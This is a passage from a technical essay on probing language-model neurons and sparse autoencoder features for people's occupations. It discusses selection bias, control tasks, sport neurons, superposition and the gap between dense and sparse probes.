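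For one neuron, ranking by mean difference takes the least compute and does as well as the method that takes the most. But the comparison somewhat favors mean difference. To save time, Gurnee and colleagues first reduced each layer to the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean difference, and optimal sparse probing considered only the top 50. In a large layer, this filtering could remove a neuron like B before any other method scored it. L1 weights do worst with one neuron and best with eight, as expected of a ranking that scores neurons as members of a group.

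Randomly chosen neurons score 0.573, well above the roughly 0.33 that always answering "yes" would average over the collection, based on the share of positives in each dataset. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that even random neurons contain substantial information about these features. But selection probably raised the random neurons' score. They describe the filter as applying to all experiments, in which case the random neurons were drawn from the 1,024 that already looked promising, and the score is again that of the best layer.

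### How searching inflates a score

When a search picks the highest-scoring neuron out of thousands, that neuron's score is usually partly luck. Suppose we randomly label 200 passages, 100 per class, so that no neuron has any real connection with the labels. Most neurons will have an AUROC near 0.5, but if the neurons vary independently, the best of 10,000 will reach about 0.66 by chance. The effect is much smaller in larger datasets. With 1,000 positives and 5,000 negatives, roughly the size of an occupation task, the best neuron will reach only about 0.54.

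Testing the top-scoring neuron on new passages removes the effect of lucky selection, because a neuron that scored well only by chance would fall back to an AUROC of about 0.5. Ideally, all passages about one person go into the same part of the data, so that the neuron is also tested on new people. Gurnee and colleagues report their scores on held-out passages.

They choose the layer, however, by taking the highest test score over all layers, which biases the reported score upward. If they held out a fifth of the occupation passages, chance alone would typically move the F1 of the neuron in the example by about 0.02 in either direction. The best of 32 equally good layers would then score about 0.04 too high on average, and the best of 6 about 0.02 too high. The real bias is probably smaller, because these figures assume that chance errors in different layers are independent, and they are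 not when every layer processes the same passages. The bias still favours larger models, because the smallest Pythia model has 6 layers and the largest has 32. It is small compared with a difference of 0.26 between a random and a selected neuron, but it could account for all of a 0.02 difference between two models.

The standard remedy is to add a third set of passages, the selection set. Researchers fit each candidate on the training set, choose the neuron and layer on the selection set, and use the test set once, at the end. Kantamneni and colleagues largely follow this procedure. They choose each probe's settings on validation data, which is 20% of the training examples for all but small datasets, and then score the probe on a separate test set. They acknowledge that they used test scores to decide which sparse autoencoder to use and how many of its features to give the probe, which they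 call a slight leakage.

Shuffling the labels checks whether a procedure has such leaks. If it has none, the test score with shuffled labels should be at chance level. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes on 13 language models had accuracies between 0.69 and 0.91 on a task with three classes. With shuffled labels, the average was 0.332, very close to the chance level of one third. For a single-neuron probe, the shuffled run should repeat the entire search, including the choice of layer. Repeating this run a few hundred times would show how high the best score can get by chance.

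A random-direction baseline tests whether single neurons make better probes than arbitrary mixtures of neurons. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied a layer's activations by a random matrix, so that each new coordinate combined all the neurons. They then took the 100 coordinates with the largest mean difference, trained a probe on each, and kept the 50 best. They did the same with the real neurons, so that both groups benefited equally from the search. The neurons did better on average over five random matrices. However, this test used two-word phrases such as "social security" in the early layers of one model. For their other features, including occupations, they compared the selected neurons with random directions chosen without a search, which is a much easier baseline to beat.

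Recent studies show why selected neurons should also be compared with random ones. In *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), a study of how medical language models make things up, the selected neurons had an AUROC of 0.8084 in one setting, and random sets of the same size had 0.8069. *NeuroActiSep* (2026) describes a test on false answers to factual questions that compared each selected set with 250 random sets, matched for the number of neurons from each layer. The advantage of selection shrank as the sets grew from 4 neurons to 256. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In Gurnee and colleagues' averages, the advantage of selecting by mean difference also falls, from 0.26 with one neuron to about 0.14 with eight. A good score from hundreds of neurons is therefore weak evidence that those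 particular neurons matter, but the choice of neuron makes a large difference when the probe uses only one.

### Control tasks

A powerful enough probe can also do well by memorising names that appear in both the training and test passages.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring a probe's selectivity, which is its accuracy on a real task minus its accuracy on a control task. Their real task was to predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it appeared. The random labels follow no rule of grammar, so a probe can only learn them word by word.

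| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network probe could have reached that accuracy largely by memorising. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which helps a probe that memorises.

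A control task for occupations would assign each name a random occupation and keep it in every passage with that name. Each occupation should be as common among the random labels as among the real ones, since F1 depends on the share of positives. *A multilabel approach to morphosyntactic probing* (2021) draws its control labels this way and compares F1 scores.

A single-neuron probe can hardly memorise random labels, because it has too little capacity. Specifying one of 10,000 neurons and one of 6,000 possible cut-offs takes about 26 bits, whereas storing random labels for 2,000 names takes about 1,300 bits if one in six is positive. Gurnee and colleagues list this limited capacity as one advantage of sparse probes. The control task matters more for dense probes, which may outperform the best neuron partly by memorising names.

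*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks, pointing out that a lookup table can solve them without learning any parameters, by returning the label each word had in the training data. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probes ran on a random model instead of a trained one, so the score depends on the model's activations as well as on the probe. Low selectivity may therefore just mean that the activations identify each word very clearly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as the baseline for a probe's accuracy.

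### A good ranking and a good classifier

Most of these methods first rank the neurons and then train a classifier on the best ones. Antverg and Belinkov warn that the classifier's score is a poor guide to the quality of the ranking. They took two probes, one linear and one that assumes the activations follow bell curves, and gave each of them the neurons from seven rankings. Three of the rankings came from different selection methods, three were the same rankings reversed, and one was random. (Their "neurons" were coordinates of each layer's output and not MLP neurons, but the problem is the same.)

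The comparison covered 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer. In nearly half, every proper ranking beat the random one and the random one beat every reversed one, as one would hope. In the rest, one probe using a random or even a reversed ranking could beat the other probe using its own supposedly best neurons. The bell-curve probe was sometimes ahead because it memorised words, as its low selectivity showed, and sometimes far behind because the activations didn't follow bell curves. With small sets of neurons, the linear probe even did better with the other probe's ranking than with its own. So accuracy depends on the classifier as well as the neurons, and it can be low for good neurons or high for bad ones.

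Optimal sparse probing answers this by making the choice of neurons and the fitting of the classifier one problem. It looks for weights w and a constant b that minimise

Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w · aᵢ + b)) + λ‖w‖²

where at most k of the weights may differ from zero. Here aᵢ is the list of activations for passage i, and yᵢ is 1 for athletes and −1 for others. The sum penalises every passage that is on the wrong side of the cut-off or too close to it, and the λ term keeps the weights small. If the algorithm finishes, it has proved that no other set of k neurons has a lower value, so nobody can blame a poor score on a poor ranking.

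In practice, the optimality guarantee covers only the 50 neurons that survive the filter. Gurnee and colleagues also stopped the algorithm after 60 seconds, a limit it often reached, especially for larger k. The algorithm minimises the formula above on the training passages, which isn't the same as maximising F1 on new ones. This is how its average F1 can be 0.831, slightly below the 0.832 average for the mean difference method.

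How neurons are ranked is mostly not a concern for a single-neuron probe, because researchers can test every candidate neuron and the classifier only has to set a threshold.

### What a weak score is weak compared with

A neuron's F1 can be called weak only after comparing it with several baselines. The lowest is the score for always answering "yes", which is 0.29 for an occupation with one positive in six. A higher baseline is the best score from an equally thorough search through random directions. The best score from a search with shuffled labels shows how much of the result could be due to chance. For passages, the neuron can also be compared with a classifier that sees only the words before the name, since a word like "quarterback" may reveal the occupation.

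The highest possible F1 may be below 1. Missing labels would limit the perfect actor neuron described earlier to an F1 of 0.91, and people whose occupation the model never learned would lower the maximum further. A dense probe on the same layer gives a rough idea of how much information a linear classifier can find there, as long as it is tested on people who weren't in its training set.

Suppose the best singer neuron has an F1 of 0.60. If a dense probe on the whole layer reaches 0.90, much of the layer's information about singers lies outside that neuron. If the dense probe reaches only 0.63, the neuron does almost as well as the whole layer, and its low score is more likely due to faulty labels, unhelpful passages or singers the model has no information about.

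## What neurons picked out by occupation probes respond to

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues searched the seven Pythia models and found single neurons that separate players of one sport from other athletes, women from men, and living people from dead ones. But when they looked more closely at the sport neurons, they found that most responded to anything connected with the sport, and one seemed to respond to Canada.

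### The best neuron for each label

Gurnee and colleagues plotted the F1 of the best single neuron for each label and model size. The plots have no exact figures, but the researchers describe most of the neurons in their case studies, including the sport neurons, as having excellent classification performance. For comparison, always answering "yes" scores 0.29 for an occupation, 0.33 for a sport and 0.67 for gender or being alive.

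Gender and whether a person is alive are useful comparisons because they are also facts about people, and the passages come from the same source. Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons that predict each of them, although switching off individual neurons of this kind had little effect on the model's answers. Both properties have only two values in these datasets, which makes them easier to predict from a single neuron. If a neuron's activation is high for "female" and low for "male", one cut-off can separate the two labels, whereas separating six occupations would take more than one.

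These neurons may also respond to something other than the label. Text about dead people is more often about the distant past, so a neuron that responds to historical subjects would predict "dead" fairly well. Gurnee and colleagues describe a check for such alternatives only for the athlete neurons, so it is less clear what the gender and alive-or-dead neurons respond to.

It is unclear whether anyone has repeated the single-neuron occupation probes on models released in 2025 or 2026. Kantamneni and colleagues reused the occupation tasks on models newer than Pythia, but they studied sparse autoencoder features. Repeating the single-neuron probes would be fairly straightforward, because the labelled passages work for any model once the names have been matched to its tokens. Gurnee and colleagues also released their code and lists of relevant neurons in the *sparse-probing* repository. The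 lists are for the original Pythia models, which EleutherAI has since updated, so a neuron with the same layer and number may do something different in the current version.

### What changes with model size

Gurnee and colleagues found that larger models represent factual labels, which include occupations, with fewer neurons on average. The number of neurons representing parts of speech and compound words changed little with model size. The researchers conclude that only sufficiently large models represent factual features with single neurons.

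They explain this with the quantization hypothesis, which holds that models learn features in order of how much each one improves their predictions. Nearly every sentence has a verb, so even a small model gains a lot from recognising verbs. Far fewer mention a basketball player, so a model would learn to recognise basketball players only once it had the capacity for rarer features.

A larger model can split one broad neuron into several narrow ones. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of text in capital letters. A small model might have one neuron for all such text, while a large one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and people shouting on the internet. The best single-neuron score for "capital letters" would then fall as the model grew, even though the larger model represents more about such text. The best score for "athlete" could fall in the same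 way if a small model had one neuron for all athletes and a large one had a neuron for each sport.

As models got larger, some individual features gained a dedicated neuron, some split, and many stayed the same or appeared "somewhat randomly". The average trend for factual features is therefore a poor predictor for any one occupation. If one model lacks a good journalist neuron, the next size up may still have one.

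All seven models were trained on the same text in the same order and for the same number of steps, so differences in training data can't explain the trend. The larger models have more neurons to search, from 2,048 per layer in the smallest to 16,384 in the largest. They have probably also learned the occupations of more people, and this alone could give a politician neuron a higher F1 in the largest model, because it would respond to more of the politicians. Testing every model only on people whose occupations all seven predict correctly would separate this effect from a change in how the models represent occupations.

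### From athlete neurons to sport neurons

Gurnee and colleagues found the sport neurons using the dataset in which every passage ends with an athlete's name and the task is to pick out one sport. To find out what else activated these neurons, they ran the models on a larger body of ordinary text. They averaged each neuron's activation over all occurrences of each vocabulary token, then looked at the tokens with the highest averages.

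The neurons picked out by the probes responded to tokens related to a particular sport in general, including athletes' names. A neuron specific to basketball players should respond almost only to parts of those players' names. Gurnee and colleagues therefore suggest thinking of the neurons they found as "generalized sport neurons".

The original dataset couldn't have revealed this, because its negative examples are all players of other sports.

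A topic neuron can still carry information about a person if it fires on "LeBron James" because the model has learned to connect that name with basketball, rather than because of the preceding text. But "connected with basketball" is a broader category than "plays basketball", because it also covers coaches, commentators and club owners. A sport neuron might well fire on the name of a sports reporter, who is labelled "journalist" in the occupation dataset and is a negative example for "athlete".

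The hockey neuron was an exception, as its highest averages suggested that it responds to Canada. The choice of negative examples again explains how it could have been mistaken for a hockey neuron. Many ice hockey players are Canadian, while the other passages in the dataset are about American football, association football, baseball and basketball players, few of whom are. If a Canada neuron fired on 70% of 1,000 hockey passages, because the player or the team is Canadian, and on 2% of 4,000 passages about other sports, its precision would be 700/780, or 0.90, its recall 0.70, and its F1 0.79. This is far above the 0.33 for always answering "yes", even though the neuron doesn't respond to hockey itself.

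Two more groups of people would expose the mistake:

| | Canadian hockey player | Russian hockey player | Canadian novelist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hockey neuron | high | high | low |
| Canada neuron | high | low | high |

The Russian should play for a team outside Canada, and the text before each name should not mention hockey or Canada. Other labels could be confused in a similar way. Gurnee and colleagues found that a neuron for French text also fires on French names in text that isn't French. In a dataset of names, such a neuron could seem to encode any group with many French members.

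Averaging over tokens also has weaknesses. "Jordan" is a country, a first name and a surname, so its average mixes all three uses. Tokenizers split many surnames into fragments that also occur in unrelated words. A word such as "season" may have a high average only because it often occurs in sports reports, where the neuron may be active on most tokens.

A finer check compares a neuron's activation on the same token in different contexts. Gurnee and colleagues did this for neurons that respond to programming languages, and found one that fires on the word "return" only in Go code. A similar test of a basketball neuron would compare its activation on "Jordan" in match reports, in news from the Middle East and in scientific papers. Researchers know less about how a model computes such contextual properties. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) calls this a remaining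 challenge and begins to address it in GPT-2 Small, an older model, by splitting its first-layer attention into a part that depends on position and a part that depends on content.

One can also interpret a neuron from its output vector v. Multiplying v by the model's unembedding matrix, which turns the residual stream into a score for each possible next token, shows which tokens the neuron directly makes more or less likely. Gurnee and colleagues did this for neurons that fire on punctuation at the end of a sentence. As expected, these neurons raised the probability of most capitalised tokens, but they also raised that of a few lower-case ones such as "amazon" and "wordpress", which suggested that they also help predict web addresses. The same method could help interpret the supposed hockey neuron by showing whether it raises the probability of "puck" or of "Toronto".

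### Four explanations for the same score

So far the neurons have had good scores that were easy to misinterpret. A poor score is just as ambiguous. Suppose that the best neuron for a label has an F1 of 0.67. Each of the following neurons would have exactly that score:

| Explanation | Label | The neuron fires on | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different category boundary | actor | every actor and every singer, who are equally common | 0.50 | 1.00 |
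| Union | athlete | every association footballer, and half of the athletes are association footballers | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Composition | living footballer | every footballer, and half of the footballers are alive | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Superposition | athlete | every athlete and one in five other people, where one person in six is an athlete | 0.50 | 1.00 |

With a different category boundary, the model has a clean category that doesn't match the Wikidata label. The neuron in the table responds to performers, so it would score 0.67 for "actor", 0.67 for "singer" and 1 for a new label, "performer", that covers both. If the same neuron comes first in the searches for two related labels, it is therefore worth merging the labels and scoring the neuron again. Gurnee and colleagues warn against assuming that a model's categories will be familiar or convenient to people.

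A researcher with enough freedom to redefine the label can find a description that fits almost any list of names. Researchers should therefore choose the new label using one set of passages and score it on another.

It can also be hard to decide whether a neuron responds to one broad category or to several unrelated ones. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish polysemantic neurons from faceted ones, which respond to different things with a shared meaning. Their example of a faceted neuron responds to knives, forks and spoons, which are all cutlery, while one that responds to dice and poetry is polysemantic. They acknowledge that "shared meaning" is subjective. A neuron that fires on boxers, swimmers and racing drivers seems to be an athlete neuron, but if it also fires on ballet dancers, the right label is less obvious.

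### Five perfect neurons with poor scores

In a union, the label covers several narrower categories, each with its own neuron. Gurnee and colleagues use "athlete" as their example. Suppose there are five equally common sports, every athlete plays exactly one, and each sport has a neuron that fires on all of its players and nobody else.

As a single-neuron probe for "athlete", the basketball neuron never wrongly flags anyone, so its precision is 1. But it finds only one athlete in five, so its recall is 0.2:

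F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.2 / (1 + 0.2) = 0.33

If one person in six is an athlete, always answering "yes" scores 0.29, so this perfect basketball neuron looks almost worthless. A probe that may use more of the neurons, and answers "athlete" if any of them fires, does much better:

| Sport neurons used | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
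| 4 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The single-neuron score also depends on how common each sport is in the dataset. If half of the athletes were association footballers, the football neuron's F1 for "athlete" would be 0.67, as in the earlier table. Adding more footballers would raise the score further without any change in the model.

The search could even miss all five perfect sport neurons. If another neuron in the layer fires on 90% of athletes and 10% of other people, its F1 is 0.75. It would come first in the search for "athlete", and a researcher would report only that neuron.

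Gurnee and colleagues probed for each sport separately and found neurons for particular sports, which gives the union explanation some support. But these neurons respond to sports as topics, so together they cover something closer to "sport" than to "athlete". The five sports also leave out tennis, swimming and running, so even perfect neurons for all five would miss athletes such as Serena Williams.

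### When neurons fire together

In superposition, no neuron is dedicated to the label or to any part of it. Suppose that a dataset contains 1,000 athletes and 5,000 other people, and that three neurons each fire on every athlete and, independently of one another, on one in five of the others. One neuron alone has an F1 of 0.67. All three fire together on only 0.2³, or 0.8%, of the people who aren't athletes, which is 40 false positives. A probe that requires all three to fire therefore has a precision of 0.96 and an F1 of 0.98.

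A poor score with one neuron and a good score with several could therefore result from either a union or superposition. Gurnee and colleagues propose telling them apart by checking which neurons fire on the same examples (co-activation). Each athlete activates only the neuron for their own sport in the union, but all three neurons in this case of superposition.

Real neurons will be noisier, so it helps to compare their co-activation rate with chance. If two unrelated neurons each fire on 20% of athletes, both will fire on about 4%. A rate near zero suggests a union, and a rate well above 4% suggests that the neurons jointly represent something. Even in a union, some athletes will activate both neurons, such as Michael Jordan, who played both professional basketball and professional baseball. If the neurons respond to topics, a passage could also activate both, for example by mentioning a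 basketball player at a baseball game.

Neurons that activate together for a label don't always indicate superposition. Gurnee and colleagues give the counterexample of "living female footballer". A model might have no neuron for this category because it can combine separate neurons for "living", "female" and "footballer". This is called composition, and it applies when a label is the overlap of several categories. A living female footballer would activate all three neurons, just as an athlete activates several neurons in the example of superposition.

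Suppose a dataset contains 8,000 people, with 1,000 in each of the eight combinations of living or dead, female or male, and footballer or not. All three neurons are perfect at their own task:

| Neurons required to fire | People flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "footballer" | 4,000 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| "footballer" and "female" | 2,000 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| "footballer", "female" and "living" | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

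With composition, F1 rises with each added neuron, as it does with superposition, and all three neurons fire on every positive example. The two cases differ in how the neurons respond to everyone else. With composition, each neuron has a simple meaning, so the "female" neuron would score perfectly on a probe for "female". Changing one property, such as by moving from living female footballers to living male ones, should turn off the "female" neuron and leave the other two unchanged. If the neurons are in superposition, there is no reason to expect this pattern.

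Composition can be difficult to distinguish from a different category boundary, because in both cases the neuron responds to something broader than the label. If another neuron in the layer separates living footballers from dead ones, the model can combine the two to represent "living footballer". If no other neuron or combination of neurons in the layer does so, the layer represents only the broader category. The second neuron could also be in another layer, where a probe on this layer can't find it. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that models almost certainly combine neurons across layers, and leave this to future work.

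Superposition doesn't always make neurons fire together either. For example, three neurons could represent all six occupations with a code:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | on | off | off |
| Athlete | off | on | off |
| Journalist | off | off | on |
| Politician | on | on | off |
| Researcher | on | off | on |
| Singer | off | on | on |

Each neuron is active for three of the six occupations, so if all six are equally common, the best single-neuron F1 for each is 0.50. A linear probe on all three neurons makes no mistakes. But an athlete activates only one neuron, so someone who only counted active neurons would wrongly infer a union. Checking which neuron is active avoids this error, because all athletes here activate neuron 2, whereas in a union basketball players and baseball players activate different neurons. Gurnee and colleagues studied only yes-or-no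 labels and say they aren't confident that their findings would carry over to cleverly encoded features with several values.

Features in superposition share neurons and can interfere with one another. In very small networks, training tends to produce superposition between features that rarely occur together, rather than between those that often do. Gurnee and colleagues argue that this makes two-word phrases well suited to superposition, because a token that ends "social security" can't also end "prime factors". The same is true of occupations to some extent, because most surnames in a passage belong to someone with one main occupation, although people like Ronald Reagan are exceptions.

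However, they argue that superposition works best for features that are clearly either present or absent. The phrase "social security" is such a feature, but a person's occupation may not be. If the model doesn't recognise a name, it may have to infer from many small clues in the text that the person is probably an athlete. Its neurons would then take intermediate values, which are easily confused with interference from other features. Occupation might therefore be easier to represent in superposition for famous names than for obscure ones. Measuring co-activation separately for famous and obscure names could test this.

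### Precision, recall and their limits

The precision and recall of the best neuron can narrow down these explanations before further tests. High precision with low recall suggests that the neuron responds to something narrower than the label, as when the label is a union of several categories. Low precision with high recall fits the other three explanations. The compound-word neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found, which are their clearest cases of superposition, all had higher recall than precision.

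However, precision also drops when athletes are rare in the dataset, and the class weights that Gurnee and colleagues used favour recall. Researchers should check who the false positives are before concluding that a neuron has a broad meaning. If most of them are singers, the neuron may respond to performers. If they are spread evenly over the other five occupations, interference or noise is more likely.

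Recall can also be low because the model learned too little about some people to represent their occupations. This is probably the reason if a politician neuron's recall is much higher for famous politicians than for obscure ones. If the famous politicians it doesn't activate for are nearly all from one country or period, the neuron probably responds to a narrower category than politicians.

### Why the most active examples mislead

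Researchers often interpret a neuron by reading the 20 or so passages that activate it most strongly. In a collection of 300 million tokens, 20 examples are only one token in 15 million.

Gurnee and colleagues show that the examples that activate a neuron most can leave out much of what it responds to. In 300 million tokens, a neuron in the second layer of the smallest Pythia model fired on many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors". When they ran the model on 10 billion tokens, 16 of the neuron's top 20 examples were the letters "he" in German words that begin with "Schönhe". Somebody who read only those 20 would conclude that the neuron detects a fragment of German and miss that it also responds to mathematical terms.

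The same thing could happen with athletes. In the sport dataset, the examples that most activate a Canada neuron would probably nearly all be hockey players, because the dataset has few other Canadians. Reading more of the top examples wouldn't help. A better sample comes from ordinary text and includes weak and moderate activations as well as the strongest ones.

More recent work suggests that a neuron often needs more than one description. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. They collected the text that activated each neuron most strongly and had a language model write a broad description of it. They then split the description into single conditions, grouped those with similar meanings, and repeatedly reworded each group's description to better predict the neuron's activations on other text. They found an average of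 4.5 to 5.5 distinct concepts per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the layer, and 2.2 to 2.5 in the other two models.

These averages don't show how many neurons are polysemantic. By design, the method initially keeps every plausible pattern, and some of the resulting groups may be facets of one meaning, like knives and forks. It also begins with the strongest activations, so it can miss whatever activates a neuron only moderately. Even after the rewording, the average correlation between predicted and actual activations was only between 0.39 and 0.66, so the descriptions leave much of the neurons' behaviour unexplained. Liu and colleagues didn't test for occupations. But if athletes were one of five things that activate a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, an occupation probe might give that neuron a high score even if its 20 most active examples included no athletes.

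## How well occupation can be read from many neurons or learned features

If the best athlete neuron in a layer scores poorly, the layer may contain little information about who is an athlete, or the information may be spread across several neurons. Researchers distinguish these cases by giving the probe more neurons and seeing how quickly its score rises.

A simple model shows what to expect. Say that a neuron's activation is d standard deviations higher on athletes than on other people, on average, and that its activations are normally distributed. If a probe adds up k such neurons and their noise is independent, then

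AUROC = Φ(d√(k/2))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Three very different layers would score as follows:

| What the layer contains | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One strong neuron (d = 2) and no other useful ones | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 64 weak neurons (d = 0.5) | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.92 | above 0.99 |
| No information about athletes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

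Sixteen weak neurons together do as well as the strong one, and 64 do better. Someone who tested only single neurons would see a score of 0.64 and might conclude that the layer barely represents athletes.

Real neurons share some of their noise because all neurons in a layer take their input from the same residual stream. If the noise in each pair of weak neurons had a correlation of 0.1, the score would level off at about 0.87, no matter how many the probe used.

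### From many neurons to one

Exhaustive search for the best set of k neurons is feasible only when k is small. For larger sets, Gurnee and colleagues used a procedure they call adaptive thresholding. They trained a probe on many neurons, kept the ones with the largest weights, trained a new probe on those, and repeated the process. The number of neurons might fall from 256 to 128, then to 64, and eventually to one.

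The retraining matters because neurons that carry the same information may share the weight. If one of two such neurons is removed, retraining can double the other's weight.

On average across the paper's features and models, going from one well-chosen neuron to eight closed between a third and a half of the gap to a perfect F1 score. The improvement for "journalist" alone could be much larger or smaller.

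For factual labels, the curve also depends on model size. Larger models needed fewer neurons on average, so their scores should fall less as k shrinks. But they store more information about the people in the dataset, which raises their scores at every k. Comparing the models only at k = 1 would mix the two effects.

One way to separate the amount of readable information from its concentration is to measure how much of it a single neuron carries. Suppose a hypothetical small model has an F1 for "singer" of 0.45 at k = 1 and 0.75 at k = 256, and a large one has 0.70 and 0.90. Always answering "yes" scores 0.29. The best neuron covers 35% of the distance from 0.29 to the 256-neuron score in the small model and 67% in the large one. The large model therefore has more readable information about singers and also concentrates it in fewer neurons. If the best neuron had covered 35% in both models,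 the difference at k = 1 would have come only from the amount of readable information.

### Occupations in the residual stream

The best evidence from newer models comes from Kantamneni and colleagues, whose 113 datasets include the six Wikidata occupations. They mostly used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, where their ordinary probes did best, and repeated the main comparisons on layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B. Their dense probes take the whole residual stream at the last token, which for the occupation tasks is the end of the person's name. Their other probes take up to k features of an existing sparse autoencoder trained on the same residual stream, so neither kind uses MLP neurons.

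They published detailed scores for a random sample of 60 datasets, including three of the six occupations and two tasks that give the model only a name. These are the AUROCs for Gemma-2-9B:

| Task | Input | Dense probe | 128 features (68 active per token) | 128 features (408 active per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalist | passage | 0.961 | 0.933 | 0.939 |
| Politician | passage | 0.981 | 0.948 | 0.959 |
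| Singer | passage | 0.959 | 0.925 | 0.946 |
| Politician, among historical figures | bare name | 0.750 | 0.738 | 0.746 |
| Basketball player, among athletes | bare name | 0.995 | 0.990 | 0.988 |

The last two columns are for two dictionaries that differ in how many features are active for a typical token.

The neurons together contain information about occupation. In passages, the dense probe ranks a random politician above a random person with another occupation 98% of the time. The figure may be slightly lower for people the probe has never seen, because a dense probe can memorise names.

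The score for politicians among historical figures is much lower, at 0.750. These figures are given by name only, without a passage that might reveal their jobs, so clues in the text may explain part of the difference. The people also differ, since many of the historical figures are obscure and the non-politicians may include rulers and generals, who are harder to tell from politicians than singers are.

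Names alone can work very well, as the basketball task shows. Those names come from a modern sports database, and the model has probably read a lot about the players. The score of 0.995 is hard to explain without stored knowledge about individual players, although some names may hint at a sport through the player's nationality.

Kantamneni and colleagues also averaged each feature over the whole passage instead of taking its value at the last token. With the sparser dictionary, this lowered the AUROC from 0.933 to 0.809 for journalists, from 0.948 to 0.892 for politicians, and from 0.925 to 0.869 for singers. The information therefore seems to be concentrated near the name, and the general subject of the passage seems to be a weaker clue to the occupation. A single word, such as "quarterback", could still be a strong clue, because averaging over more than a hundred tokens would dilute its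 effect.

### What a dense probe implies for neurons

The residual stream at layer 20 contains the summed output of all earlier layers, including attention layers, so a high score there doesn't show that the neurons of any particular MLP layer carry the information. The right comparison for a single neuron is a dense probe on the activations of the neurons in its own layer.

A logistic probe on the residual stream is more closely related to the MLP neurons in the next layer, however. Both begin by taking a weighted sum of h and adding a constant, apart from the rescaling γ in the neuron's case. If one of those neurons had input weights similar to the politician probe's, it would separate politicians from other people about as well as the probe does. The score of 0.981 therefore shows that a very good politician neuron is possible in Gemma-2-9B. It doesn't show that training produced one,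 because the probe's weights were fitted to the Wikidata labels, whereas the model's own weights were trained to predict text.

### Why learned features do slightly worse

In all five rows of the table, the dense probe beats both probes on sparse autoencoder features. For politicians, it puts a random pair in the wrong order 1.9% of the time, compared with 4.1% for the better of the two feature probes.

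Kantamneni and colleagues found the same pattern across their collection. Probes on features performed best on only 2.2% of the datasets when compared with five standard methods, including logistic regression, decision trees and small neural networks. Adding feature probes to the standard methods also brought no consistent improvement when data were difficult, for example when there were few training examples, few positives or many wrong labels. They had expected features to help most in these conditions. Wrong labels are a concern with Wikidata, and a dictionary of clean concepts might have made a probe less likely to fit the errors. The Llama results were similar, although features did better on a few datasets.

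Some of the loss probably occurs because the autoencoder reconstructs the residual stream only approximately. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4 and substituted its reconstruction for the residual stream at one layer. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power. The same autoencoder preserved 98.2% of performance by a more common measure, which compares the damage with that from setting the whole stream to zero. An occupation could easily be part of what the autoencoder loses, so the absence of an "athlete" feature is weak evidence that the model doesn't encode that occupation.

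The limit of 128 features may matter too. In another experiment, Kantamneni and colleagues varied the number of features, k, from 1 to 512, and AUROC rose with k on almost all the datasets. Some scores jumped at a particular k, as would happen if an essential feature had just been added to the probe. Most rose fairly smoothly, which suggests that the information for a typical label is spread over many features, even in a dictionary built to separate concepts.

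Researchers can shrink the gap between dense and sparse probes by training the dictionary for it. Malandri, Mercorio and Serino (2026), in *ProbeSAE*, fine-tune an existing sparse autoencoder with the loss

L = reconstruction error + λ · (number of active features) + β · (error of a sparse probe on the labels)

The last term rewards the dictionary for making the labelled concept easy to read from its features. This may be useful for building a classifier, but it makes the features worse evidence about the original model. A dictionary trained this way on occupation labels could contain an "actor" feature because the training rewarded it.

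### One feature as a probe

Researchers can test a sparse autoencoder feature in the same way as a neuron. Gao and colleagues did this in 2024, on GPT-2 small and models of the GPT-4 family, for 61 yes-or-no tasks that include the Wikidata occupations. They modelled the test on the single-neuron probes of Gurnee and colleagues. For each task they looked for the feature i with the lowest loss:

loss = −average of [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], with p = 1 / (1 + e^−(wzᵢ + b))

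Here y is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one, and zᵢ is the feature's value. If one person in six is an actor, a probe that always predicts a probability of 1/6 has a loss of 0.45, and a perfect probe has a loss of 0.

Their autoencoder computes a value for every feature, keeps the largest few and sets the rest to zero. The probe uses the values from before this last step, so each zᵢ is a weighted sum of the residual stream plus a constant. In effect, every feature is a ready-made dense probe, and the test checks whether one of them happens to suit the task. A feature could therefore score well for "actor" even if it was never among the few kept on an actor's name.

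Larger dictionaries generally scored better, possibly because they contain more of the model's concepts. But searching through more candidates also raises the chance of finding one that scores well by luck.

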